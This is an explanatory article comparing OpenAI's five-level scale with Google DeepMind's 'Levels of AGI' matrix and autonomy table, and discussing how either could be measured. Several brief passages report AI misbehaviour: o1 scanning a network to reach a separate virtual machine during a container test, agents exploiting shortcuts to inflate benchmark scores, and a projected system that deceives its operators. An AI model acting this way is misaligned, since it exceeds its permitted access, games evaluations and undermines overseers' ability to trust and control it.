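# OpenAI's five levels and Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI compared

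## What does each scale say, and how did it become public?

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" and OpenAI's five levels were both meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Levels of AGI", which Google DeepMind researchers posted in November 2023, grades an AI system by how well it performs compared with people and by how wide a range of tasks it covers. OpenAI's scale, which Bloomberg made public in July 2024, starts at chatbots and ends at AI that can do the work of a whole organization.

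AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do, but definitions differ. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that sets out DeepMind's levels, traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technologies. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and is one of the paper's authors, popularized the term among computer scientists from 2001. They meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a definition that doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

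OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system has to do better than people, not just match them, and with a high degree of autonomy, but only at work that has economic value. Morris and colleagues saw some merit in the economic test, since it offers a yardstick. They also pointed out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, and that economic value appears only once somebody puts a system to use. A capable system that the law kept off the market might never qualify. The charter is still the source to use for OpenAI's definition, because the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeated the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity in *Our principles* but gave no new definition.

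### Google DeepMind's matrix

The DeepMind paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a category for work that argues for a view. Its authors reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, the charter definition among them, and drew out six principles that they think any definition should meet:

- Look at capabilities, not processes. An AGI need not think the way people do, or be conscious.
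- Consider both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
- Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
- Count potential, not deployment. A system that demonstrably can do the tasks qualifies even if nobody has released it.
- Use tasks that resemble real ones and that people value, which the authors call ecological validity.
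- Describe a path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" had a precedent in the levels of driving automation, the numbered scale for self-driving cars. The researchers thought that scale had made discussion of policy and progress clearer, and they wanted the same for AGI.

The scheme combines the second and sixth principles in a matrix, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The table below follows the latest version of the paper, from September 2025, and includes a selection of its examples. The paper describes their placements as approximate.

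| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Level 0: No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software; compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| DeepMind Level 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| DeepMind Level 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson | "Competent AGI": none |
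| DeepMind Level 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI": none |
| DeepMind Level 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI": none |
| DeepMind Level 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | The protein-structure predictor AlphaFold; the chess program Stockfish | "Artificial superintelligence" (ASI): none |

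The percentiles in DeepMind Levels 2 through 4 refer to adults who have the skill in question. To reach DeepMind Level 2 in English writing, for example, a system has to do at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. DeepMind Level 1 compares systems with unskilled people instead.

"Levels of AGI" does not always keep to its standard of comparing systems with people skilled at the task. It rates DALL-E 2 "Expert" because the program makes better images than most people could draw, but no higher because the program drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced garbled text. Most people are not skilled at drawing, though, and the program might have rated lower against illustrators alone. The paper adds that in practice DALL-E 2 might be only "Competent", because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

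Some systems had already reached the top of the narrow column. "Levels of AGI" places AlphaFold at DeepMind Level 5 because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape better than the world's leading scientists. But AlphaFold does nothing else, and high performance on one task brings a system no closer to the general column, where the paper fills only the bottom two cells.

A system's rating in the general column is the minimum performance it reaches over *most* tasks, so a few brilliant results cannot raise it. A "Competent AGI" has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and may be "Expert" or even "Superhuman" on some of them. Under this rule, *Levels of AGI* rated the ChatGPT of 2023 and its rivals "Emerging AGI" overall. It judged them already "Competent" at short essays and simple coding, but still "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and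 those that depend on getting facts right. The label is a little unfortunate, since "AGI" here is the name of the column and does not mean that ChatGPT had matched human abilities in general. The paper suggested that developers publish all of a model's ratings in its documentation, so that users would know to expect uneven performance.

ASI, at the other end of the column, outperforms all humans and may also do things that no human can do at all. "Levels of AGI" gives the examples of decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data and communicating with animals.

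They also expected the dangers to change from one level to the next. They thought most risk below "Expert AGI" would come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At "Expert AGI" they expected job losses and economic disruption as machines became able to replace workers in more and more industries. They placed most of the extreme worries, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a mistaken goal, at "Exceptional AGI" and ASI. The paper has a separate table of autonomy levels for how much of a task people actually hand over to an AI.

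One name in the matrix has changed since 2023. DeepMind Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", but the authors now prefer "Exceptional", which they think describes the level better. Older accounts use the original name, including the list in Goldman's (2024) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. The authors did not update their ratings when they changed the name. The 2025 version still describes language models as they stood in September 2023, so the empty cells in the general column do not apply to anything released later.

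Google DeepMind still uses the scheme as a reference point. Its 2026 paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats the 2023 levels as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented its scale to employees at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday, July 9, 2024, and a spokesperson described it to Bloomberg, which published the story that Thursday. PYMNTS gives both dates. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reproduces the opening of the original report, by Rachel Metz with Shirin Ghaffary, and the South African news site TechCentral republished a longer portion.

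Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that gives each level a name and a one-line description. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them. Bloomberg's article described most of the levels somewhat more fully.

| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Level 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in 2024, which can converse with people |
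| OpenAI Level 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| OpenAI Level 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
| OpenAI Level 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| OpenAI Level 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

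The fuller wording in places changes what a system would have to do. A program that books a restaurant table takes an action, so it might meet the document's wording for OpenAI Level 3. It would fall well short of the fuller wording, which describes working alone for several days.

OpenAI's Level 2 compares a system to a person with a doctorate, which sounds like a high standard, but the problems are "basic" and the person has no tools, presumably not even a reference book or a calculator. PYMNTS dropped both qualifiers in its summary of the Bloomberg story. This made the level sound much more impressive, as solving problems as well as a human with a doctorate-level education.

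The two descriptions of OpenAI Level 4 differ even more. One is of AI that aids in invention, as an assistant would, and the other is of AI that comes up with innovations itself. The weaker version was arguably within reach already. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, made this point in *5 Steps That OpenAI Thinks Will Lead to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), noting that ChatGPT, with a bit of guidance, could think up a new app and then write the code and promotional material for it. OpenAI had just told its staff that it was still at OpenAI Level 1, so either it meant the stronger version or it did not expect systems to climb the levels strictly in order, and neither description makes clear which.

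Executives told employees that OpenAI was at OpenAI Level 1 and close to reaching OpenAI Level 2. An unnamed person familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that the leadership demonstrated a research project with the GPT-4 model that OpenAI thought showed new skills close to human reasoning. The spokesperson said only that the company is always testing new capabilities internally. Around the same time, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry, which aimed at AI that could plan ahead and work through problems in several steps. That fits the claim about OpenAI Level 2, but neither TechCentral's copy of the Bloomberg article nor Axios' summary of both reports identifies Strawberry as the project in the demonstration.

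Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI had put the levels together, and the company considered them a work in progress. It planned to show them to investors and others outside the company and collect feedback from employees, investors and its board, and it might adjust them over time.

OpenAI itself then mentioned the levels publicly on X. *5 Steps That OpenAI Thinks Will Lead to Artificial Intelligence*, from July 26, dates the post to July 23 and quotes OpenAI as saying it was developing levels "to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress" and would share more soon. The quoted text contains no names, definitions or thresholds. The post was part of a series about safety, other parts of which appear in DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024), dated July 23. Five US senators had written to Altman demanding information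 about OpenAI's safety practices and its agreements with employees. In the posts, OpenAI defended its risk framework and whistleblower policy, and presented the levels as further evidence that it took safety seriously.

The public record is much fuller for DeepMind's scale than for OpenAI's. Anyone can read the DeepMind paper, follow its reasons for each threshold and see what its authors changed later. For OpenAI's scale, the public had only three sources in 2024: five short lines from an internal document, a spokesperson's account of a meeting and a post that confirmed little more than that some levels existed. The short lines and Bloomberg's article disagree about OpenAI Level 4, and OpenAI had published no text that could settle the matter. The company later drafted a paper about its levels, and WIRED saw a version from September 2024, but OpenAI has not published it.

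## How do the two sets of levels line up?

The two sets of levels don't line up one to one, because they measure different things. Each of OpenAI's levels describes a kind of activity: holding a conversation, solving problems, taking actions, inventing, or doing the work of an organization. DeepMind's levels can apply to any activity and are based on how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. A chatbot that could converse better than any human but do nothing else would still be at OpenAI's Level 1, but it would be at the top of the narrow column in DeepMind's matrix.

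| | OpenAI's five levels | DeepMind's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| What the levels grade | The kind of activity a system is capable of | How well a system performs, and on how many kinds of task |
| Thresholds | Short descriptions, such as "several days" of actions or the problem-solving of a person with a doctorate | Percentiles of skilled adults, from DeepMind Level 2 up |
| Narrow systems | No separate place | A column of their own |
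| Autonomy | Part of the scale, most clearly at OpenAI Level 3 | A separate table |
| Top level | AI that can do the work of an organization | ASI, which outperforms all humans |

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, reads OpenAI's scale a little differently, as a measure of the most complex task an AI can perform. That fits the top of the scale, since running an organization is surely more complex than answering questions. It fits the middle less well, because working through a statistics problem (OpenAI Level 2) may be more complex than spending three days copying figures from websites into a spreadsheet (OpenAI Level 3).

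### A worked example

Suppose System A can act on a user's behalf for three days, but performs at about the 30th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. System B only answers questions and can't take actions such as sending an email, but it performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill.

System A fits OpenAI Level 3, which sets no standard for how good the results of those several days have to be. It falls below the 50th percentile in DeepMind's matrix, so it is only an "Emerging AGI" there. System B can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but takes no actions, so it is at OpenAI Level 2. It is above the 90th percentile and below the 99th, which makes it an "Expert AGI" in DeepMind's matrix.

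| System | OpenAI's scale | DeepMind's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| System A: acts for three days, 30th percentile on most tasks | OpenAI Level 3 | DeepMind Level 1, general |
| System B: only answers questions, 95th percentile on most tasks | OpenAI Level 2 | DeepMind Level 3, general |
| AlphaFold: predicts protein structures better than any scientist | No clear place | DeepMind Level 5, narrow |

System A ranks above System B on OpenAI's scale but below it on DeepMind's. If System B's developers gave it the ability to act for several days, it would move up to OpenAI Level 3 and keep its DeepMind rating. An OpenAI Level 3 system could then be at DeepMind Level 1 or Level 3, so no table can convert one scale into the other.

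The example assumes that a system can reach an OpenAI level without meeting the ones below it. If the lower levels are required, System A probably drops to OpenAI Level 1, because a system at the 30th percentile is unlikely to match a person with a doctorate at solving problems. Both scales would then put System A and System B in the same order. The reversal returns if System A is excellent at basic problem-solving but still at the 30th percentile on most other tasks, such as writing, teaching or judging what other people want. It would then qualify for OpenAI Level 3 even if the lower levels are required, and still be an "Emerging AGI".

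A system that reaches one of DeepMind's higher performance levels also meets the thresholds for the lower ones, since any system above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. OpenAI's descriptions leave open whether its levels work the same way. Altman spoke about the order of the levels at a T-Mobile investor event in September 2024, shortly after OpenAI introduced o1, its first family of "reasoning" models. According to McKay, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, Altman said that getting from the first level to the second had taken a while, but that the second would help OpenAI reach the third quickly. This forecast of the order in which abilities would arrive doesn't settle whether a capable agent with poor reasoning would count as OpenAI Level 3.

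AlphaFold is harder still to place on OpenAI's scale. It can't hold a conversation, so it doesn't meet the description of OpenAI Level 1, and it doesn't solve problems in general or carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Yet it helps scientists make discoveries, which arguably fits the description of OpenAI Level 4 in the company's document, "AI that can aid in invention". It could be below Level 1 or at Level 4, depending on whether each level requires the ones before it. OpenAI presumably had ChatGPT's successors in mind, not specialized scientific programs. That is reasonable for a company tracking its own products, but it leaves out much of what DeepMind's narrow column covers.

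### Agents and autonomy

Agents are the third of five levels on OpenAI's scale. In the DeepMind paper, "AI as an Agent" is the last of six autonomy levels, which are in a separate table from the matrix. The matrix describes what a system can do, and the autonomy levels describe how much of a task people hand over to it.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Systems likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|
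| 0: No AI | The human does everything | None needed |
| 1: AI as a Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Expert narrow AI; Competent AGI |
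| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI (at first "Virtuoso"); ASI |

Morris and colleagues use "unlock" to mean that a system is good enough for people to deploy and adopt it successfully in that role. For some roles, they also name less capable systems that could fill the role but aren't yet likely to, such as "Emerging AGI" as a collaborator. They generally expect a narrow system to need a higher performance level than a general one for the same role, because general systems are uneven and people can use them for the tasks they do best.

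Unlocking an autonomy level does not oblige anyone to use it. Morris and colleagues give the example of fully self-driving cars, which would not replace all ordinary ones because learners need to practice, examiners need to see them drive, some people enjoy driving, and sensors can fail in extreme weather. The owners of an AGI might likewise give it full autonomy for one job and none for another. This is why Presgraves describes the autonomy levels as choices about deployment, not as a measure of how far a system can direct itself. The same language model can be a consultant to someone who asks it for a summary and a collaborator to someone who works with it all afternoon.

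The two kinds of "agent" differ in rank partly because the word has different meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, found no standard definition. Researchers may use the word for a program that calls on other software, one that pursues a goal through many steps, or one that changes its behavior over time. The survey quotes OpenAI's 2026 definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is close to the 2024 description of OpenAI Level 3.

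DeepMind's "AI as an Agent" has to do more than an OpenAI Level 3 system. The researchers assume that it will act in line with people's intentions without continuous oversight and will know when to consult a human. A program that spends three days on a task while its user checks in and corrects its mistakes could meet OpenAI's description of Level 3, but on DeepMind's table it would be closer to "AI as an Expert", or lower if the user did much of the work.

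Agents in OpenAI's sense arrived long before the AGI level that DeepMind's researchers associated with full autonomy. By mid-2026 people were using agents such as Claude Code and Manus, which carry out multi-step work within a task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions an AI-driven rewrite of a program of about 500,000 lines in under two weeks. It describes the models of the time as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. This doesn't show that the 2023 forecast was wrong, because working for days is not enough to establish that these agents are fully autonomous in the table's sense.

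*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) separates these questions by describing an agent along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The paper profiles AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, a version of Claude with access to tools, and Waymo's driverless cars in this way. The profiles are meant to help regulators, who may burden some agents needlessly and fail to oversee others if they treat different kinds alike. OpenAI's scale combines several of these dimensions into one number, so a system that gains autonomy without becoming more general can still move up. DeepMind's scheme separates generality from autonomy, but its matrix doesn't show autonomy.

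### What the scales have in common

Both scales divide the path to advanced AI into stages. Bloomberg compared DeepMind's levels to the levels of driving automation, as the researchers themselves had done, and Axios made the same comparison for OpenAI's. The driving scale has six levels, all for the same task, and the human's share of the driving falls from all of it at the lowest level to none at the highest.

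DeepMind's autonomy table is the closest match to the driving levels, since both run from a human who does everything to a machine that needs no supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise adapted the driving levels to grade the autonomy of AI agents, and treated generality separately. DeepMind's matrix is a looser fit. Morris and colleagues think a car at the top of the driving scale would probably be at DeepMind Level 4 or 5, but in the narrow column, since all it does is drive. OpenAI's scale resembles the driving levels mainly in having numbered steps. People hand over more as they go from chatting with a system to letting it act for them, but the activity also changes at each step.

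Both scales also put the chatbots of 2024 at Level 1. OpenAI placed its systems there because they could converse but were not yet solving problems at a human level. DeepMind's researchers had rated ChatGPT "Emerging" because of how poorly it did most tasks, not because of what kind of task it could do. The numbers match largely by accident, because DeepMind's scale starts at zero. If the researchers had numbered their "No AI" row 1, ChatGPT would have been at Level 2.

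The top levels of the two scales have come to resemble each other more since 2024. Morris and colleagues defined ASI as a system that outperforms every individual human, while OpenAI's Level 5 compares a system with an organization. Genewein and colleagues, two of whom (including Legg) also co-wrote the 2023 paper, now use "ASI" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They liken a group of that size to a whole research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group, and perhaps ten times faster.

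That brings ASI closer to OpenAI's Level 5, but ASI requires much more. OpenAI's description requires a system to do the work of an organization, but doesn't specify how large the organization is or how well it performs. A system that ran a small import business about as well as its human owners might qualify, but it would not be an ASI under either of DeepMind's definitions. Many copies of a system that is only "Competent" could perhaps also qualify by dividing the work among themselves.

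### How the press compared them

Bloomberg described DeepMind's framework as "five ascending levels of AI". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* counted six because it included "No AI". The matrix has six rows, but Bloomberg's count is defensible because Morris and colleagues write of five levels of performance in their conclusion, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". More importantly, Bloomberg's short description omits the second dimension, the separation of narrow systems from general ones, which Scientific American explained. A reader of Bloomberg's description would think the framework was a single ladder like OpenAI's, and would not learn that AlphaFold was already on the top row.

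In *Fortune*, Goldman called DeepMind's levels "a very different ladder" and pointed out that they do not include AI doing the work of an organization. The worked example supports the first remark, though "ladder" again leaves out the columns. Goldman also wrote that, according to the researchers, no level beyond "emerging" had been achieved. This is true only of the general column, since the paper gives examples at every level of the narrow column. Goldman evidently had general systems in mind, because the article describes "superhuman" as performing a wide range of tasks better than all humans, but it does not mention the narrow column. The paper's ratings were also about ten months old when the article appeared.

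Axios observed that neither company's five levels refer to the possibility that AI might become autonomous, which it defined as "able to act on their own initiative without human direction". This is correct about the levels' names and one-line descriptions, but misleading about the DeepMind paper, which has a table about autonomy that ends in "fully autonomous AI". The Axios article doesn't mention that table, and it describes OpenAI's Level 3 only as "systems that can take actions", without Bloomberg's detail that they can do so for several days. A system that works for days without step-by-step instructions is autonomous in the ordinary sense of the word.

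Still, Axios was writing about initiative, and an agent that works for days on a user's behalf may never start anything by itself. Presgraves makes the same distinction and proposes testing for it by removing every prompt, schedule and outside event to see whether the system still does anything. In July 2026 Presgraves scored six systems from 0 to 5, once for their behavior during a task and once for when they were idle. Claude Code received 2.29 during tasks and 0.57 when idle, and Manus received 2.43 and 0.71. They did little between tasks, and only on schedules that users had set up.

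These scores are weak evidence about the individual products. Presgraves was the only rater, relied on public documentation for five of the six systems, and had built the sixth, a companion program called Airi, which was the only one to pass the test. But the distinction itself supports Axios's claim in the case of OpenAI's scale, where no level requires a system to act on its own initiative. The answer is less clear for DeepMind's scheme, because the table does not specify whether a "fully autonomous" AI would choose its own tasks or only carry out tasks that people assign.

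## Can either scale be used to measure a system?

Neither scale comes with a test. OpenAI's executives and Google DeepMind's researchers have placed systems on their own scales by judgment, and another evaluator could have placed the same systems elsewhere. OpenAI's levels lack clear thresholds and may not be in a meaningful order. DeepMind's have numerical thresholds but no agreed set of tasks to apply them to.

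### The order of OpenAI's levels

A higher level on OpenAI's scale may not be harder to reach than a lower one. A bakery can run well without anyone who could earn a doctorate, so doing the work of an organization (Level 5) may not require the reasoning described at Level 2. Similarly, many people who would fail a graduate exam are reliable assistants (Level 3), and many inventors (Level 4) need an assistant to manage their schedules. The five levels may simply be five uses of AI, which could arrive in any order.

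The scale also passes human level at some unspecified point. Bloomberg described it in a headline as ranking progress toward "human-level" problem solving, but a system that did all the work of a large company would do more than any one person can. Someone who took the whole scale as a path to human-level AI could badly underestimate its upper levels.

OpenAI's case for the order of its levels rests on Altman's prediction that reasoning would soon lead to agents. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* reports that he also expected agents to lead to systems that can innovate.

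The link between reasoning and agents is plausible, because an agent that works for days has to plan, notice problems and find ways around them. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) describes an OpenAI test in which o1 had to exploit a flaw in software running in a container, an isolated environment on a cloud server. When the container stopped running, o1 scanned the network and found the information it needed on a separate virtual machine. This was one episode in a test, far less than several days of work, but it shows how better problem-solving can lead to independent action.

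The link between agents and innovators is weaker. A system could in principle prove a new theorem in a single answer and never act on anyone's behalf. Even if Altman was right about the order in which these abilities would arrive, that wouldn't make them a measure. Abilities can arrive in a regular order without being levels of one ability, as walking and reading usually do in children.

### Thresholds for OpenAI's levels

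In July 2024 Axios warned that AI companies could be swapping one vague term for several others, because "reasoning" and "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. Bloomberg's fuller description compares the system to a person with a doctorate, but an evaluator would still have to choose the field of the doctorate, the problems and how many correct answers the system needs. A historian without reference books would fail many basic chemistry problems, so a system could easily beat the historian and still lose to a chemist.

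Altman nevertheless said in September 2024 that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second. Axios, which reported this, mentioned no test that o1 had to pass. Altman also compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and predicted improvements like those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If much of that improvement was to happen within OpenAI Level 2, two systems at that level could differ greatly.

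OpenAI Level 3 seems easier to test, since evaluators can watch what an agent does. Lassiter and Bent collected many existing measures, but most cover only one part of an agent's work. The Tool Dexterity Index, for example, gives an agent 1 point each time it makes the best use of a tool. It subtracts 1 point for each misuse and half a point for each time the agent ignores a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with ten opportunities that used a tool well eight times, misused one once and ignored a better one once would score (8 − 1 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. The score measures how well the agent handles tools, but not whether it could work alone for three days.

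A broader effort, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, runs agents on nine benchmarks in web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. It also analyzes the agents' logs automatically, because agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores. Lassiter and Bent still think its benchmarks are too specific to measure an agent's general characteristics.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss measuring the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, judged by the effort people typically need for them. This measure comes closer to OpenAI's description, and evaluators could use it to set the threshold for OpenAI Level 3 at tasks that take a person several days. However, Bloomberg's wording refers to the days the system itself spends taking actions. A fast agent might finish three days of human work in an hour and so never show that it could keep going for days, while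 a slower agent would qualify more easily.

OpenAI wrote a fuller account of its levels in a 2024 draft that WIRED saw. TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* describes the draft as a challenge to binary definitions, on which a system either is an AGI or isn't. This would bring OpenAI closer to DeepMind's researchers, who also wanted to describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. TMCnet adds that the draft caused friction with Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI had a clause that depended on AGI. However precise the draft is, people outside OpenAI cannot use it to rate systems because the company has not published it.

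OpenAI wrote the levels, placed its own models on them and can change them at any time. It also planned to show them to investors, so they may have been partly marketing. A commercial motive alone doesn't discredit the scale, but without a published test, outsiders can't check whether a model has reached the level OpenAI assigned it.

### DeepMind's missing benchmark

Morris and colleagues intended each level of the DeepMind scale to have a clear set of metrics, but they acknowledged that they had not proposed a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They thought creating one would be immensely complex and wanted people from many organizations and disciplines to contribute. They left open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

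These choices can change a system's level even when the system itself stays the same. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of them. It is a "Competent AGI" if "most tasks" means more than half, but not if the requirement is 90 percent, which Morris and colleagues mention only as an example of a possible rule. If the evaluators then add 50 tasks that involve learning new skills, and the system fails them all, its share falls to 70 out of 150, or about 47 percent, and it does not qualify under either rule.

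Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since individual people have uneven abilities too and still count as generally intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of a rating as the minimum performance over "most" tasks, because a reader would naturally take "most" to mean just over half.

Ruling out a level should be easier than establishing it. Morris and colleagues write that to show a system has not reached a level, evaluators only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. One such task isn't enough, however, if a system can fail some tasks and still qualify. To establish a level, evaluators would need a "living benchmark" and would have to keep adding tasks until any remaining failures were too specialized to matter in practice. Some of the tasks would be open-ended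 and need human judges, which would make them more realistic but also harder to score consistently.

Morris and colleagues also left open whether the people a system is compared with should have tools, including AI tools, when they take the tests. For a self-driving car, they thought a driver with modern safety aids might be a better comparison than a driver without them, because most drivers now have some assistance. The same reasoning applies to office work, where an accountant with an AI assistant is much harder to outperform than one with a calculator. If evaluators allow AI tools, the score at the 50th percentile of skilled adults will rise as AI improves, and a system could drop a level without getting any worse.

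### Degrees of generality

A separate problem is that DeepMind's matrix classes every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scheme a valuable starting point, but object that generality comes in degrees. They need to know how general an agent is to forecast its effects. They propose five levels of generality above zero, and placed the four systems they had profiled on that scale.

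| Generality level | What the agent can do | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Null value | No task in any domain | None |
| 1: Single speciality | Master one task, without transferring the ability even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| 2: Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| 3: Multiple task domain mastery | Work successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
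| 4: Majority task domain mastery | Work successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks | None |
| 5: Fully general | Do all human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

The objection applies to the matrix, which puts AlphaGo and a driverless car in the same column although the car has to handle many more kinds of situation. It applies less well to the paper's definition of generality, "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", which allows for degrees because a range can be wider or narrower.

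Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's alternative doesn't solve the measurement problem either. It gives no list of domains and no percentile for "mastery" or "successfully", so two evaluators could still disagree about whether an agent covers most domains. Its top level is also stricter than any level in DeepMind's general column, where a system may fail some tasks. Its levels would be most useful as extra columns in DeepMind's matrix, which would still use percentiles for performance.

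### An audit of AGI definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, asked which definitions of AGI could settle a public dispute about whether a system qualifies. Each definition received a rating of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** whether competent evaluators could agree on the result of a test.
- **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth, in a way that nobody can quietly adjust after seeing a system's results.
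- **Autonomy:** whether the definition is explicit about the role of autonomy. It need not require any.
- **Comparison:** how precisely the definition specifies the people or standard that a system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether results remain comparable over time.

The audit covered "Levels of AGI" and OpenAI's charter definition, but not OpenAI's five levels. The table also includes two definitions that come with tests. A 2025 proposal adapts human intelligence tests to compare AI with a well-educated adult, and ARC-AGI, François Chollet's series of puzzle benchmarks, tests how efficiently a system learns to do something new.

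| Criterion | DeepMind's levels | OpenAI's charter | Adapted intelligence tests | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Generality | High | Partial | High | High |
| Autonomy | High | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Comparison | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Stability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

DeepMind's scheme rated well on criteria that require only an explicit definition, but less well on those that require a finished test. Aguilera Briones found the percentiles too loosely specified to rate highly on comparison, and found no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. That choice also remains linked to Google DeepMind, which develops the kind of systems the benchmarks would rate.

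A high rating for testability doesn't mean that a test measures general intelligence. As Aguilera Briones points out, tests designed for people may not measure the same property in a machine, and ARC-AGI may measure only skill at one class of puzzle. The ratings are also one person's judgment, since Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent raters still have to try the method.

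OpenAI's five levels would probably do worse than the company's charter on these criteria. The charter requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while none of the five descriptions specifies how many kinds of work, problem or invention a system has to handle. Aguilera Briones writes that "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed," and it is hard to see what result would prove that a chatbot had failed to "aid in invention".

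### DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's own answer to the missing benchmark is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026. Its authors, who include Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition each draw on several of these. The researchers propose to measure a system in three stages:

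1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. Evaluators should ideally keep them private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and a third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give people the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. The researchers suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high school education.
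3. Calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty, and put the ten results together in a profile.

Suppose a system outperforms 80 percent of people on nine faculties but only 30 percent on learning. Although its average is 75 percent, the researchers would conclude that it has a significant weakness and would probably struggle in some real situations. This is stricter than the 2023 rule, under which good results on most tasks could make up for poor learning unless learning was compulsory.

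The new framework uses a more lenient comparison group. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 profiles compare it with adults in general. Medical knowledge, for instance, is part of the memory faculty. Most adults know little medicine, so a system could easily beat the median person in the sample and still know much less than the median doctor. A system above the 50th percentile on all ten faculties would therefore not automatically be a "Competent AGI", and the new percentiles don't translate directly into the old levels. The researchers would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human abilities.

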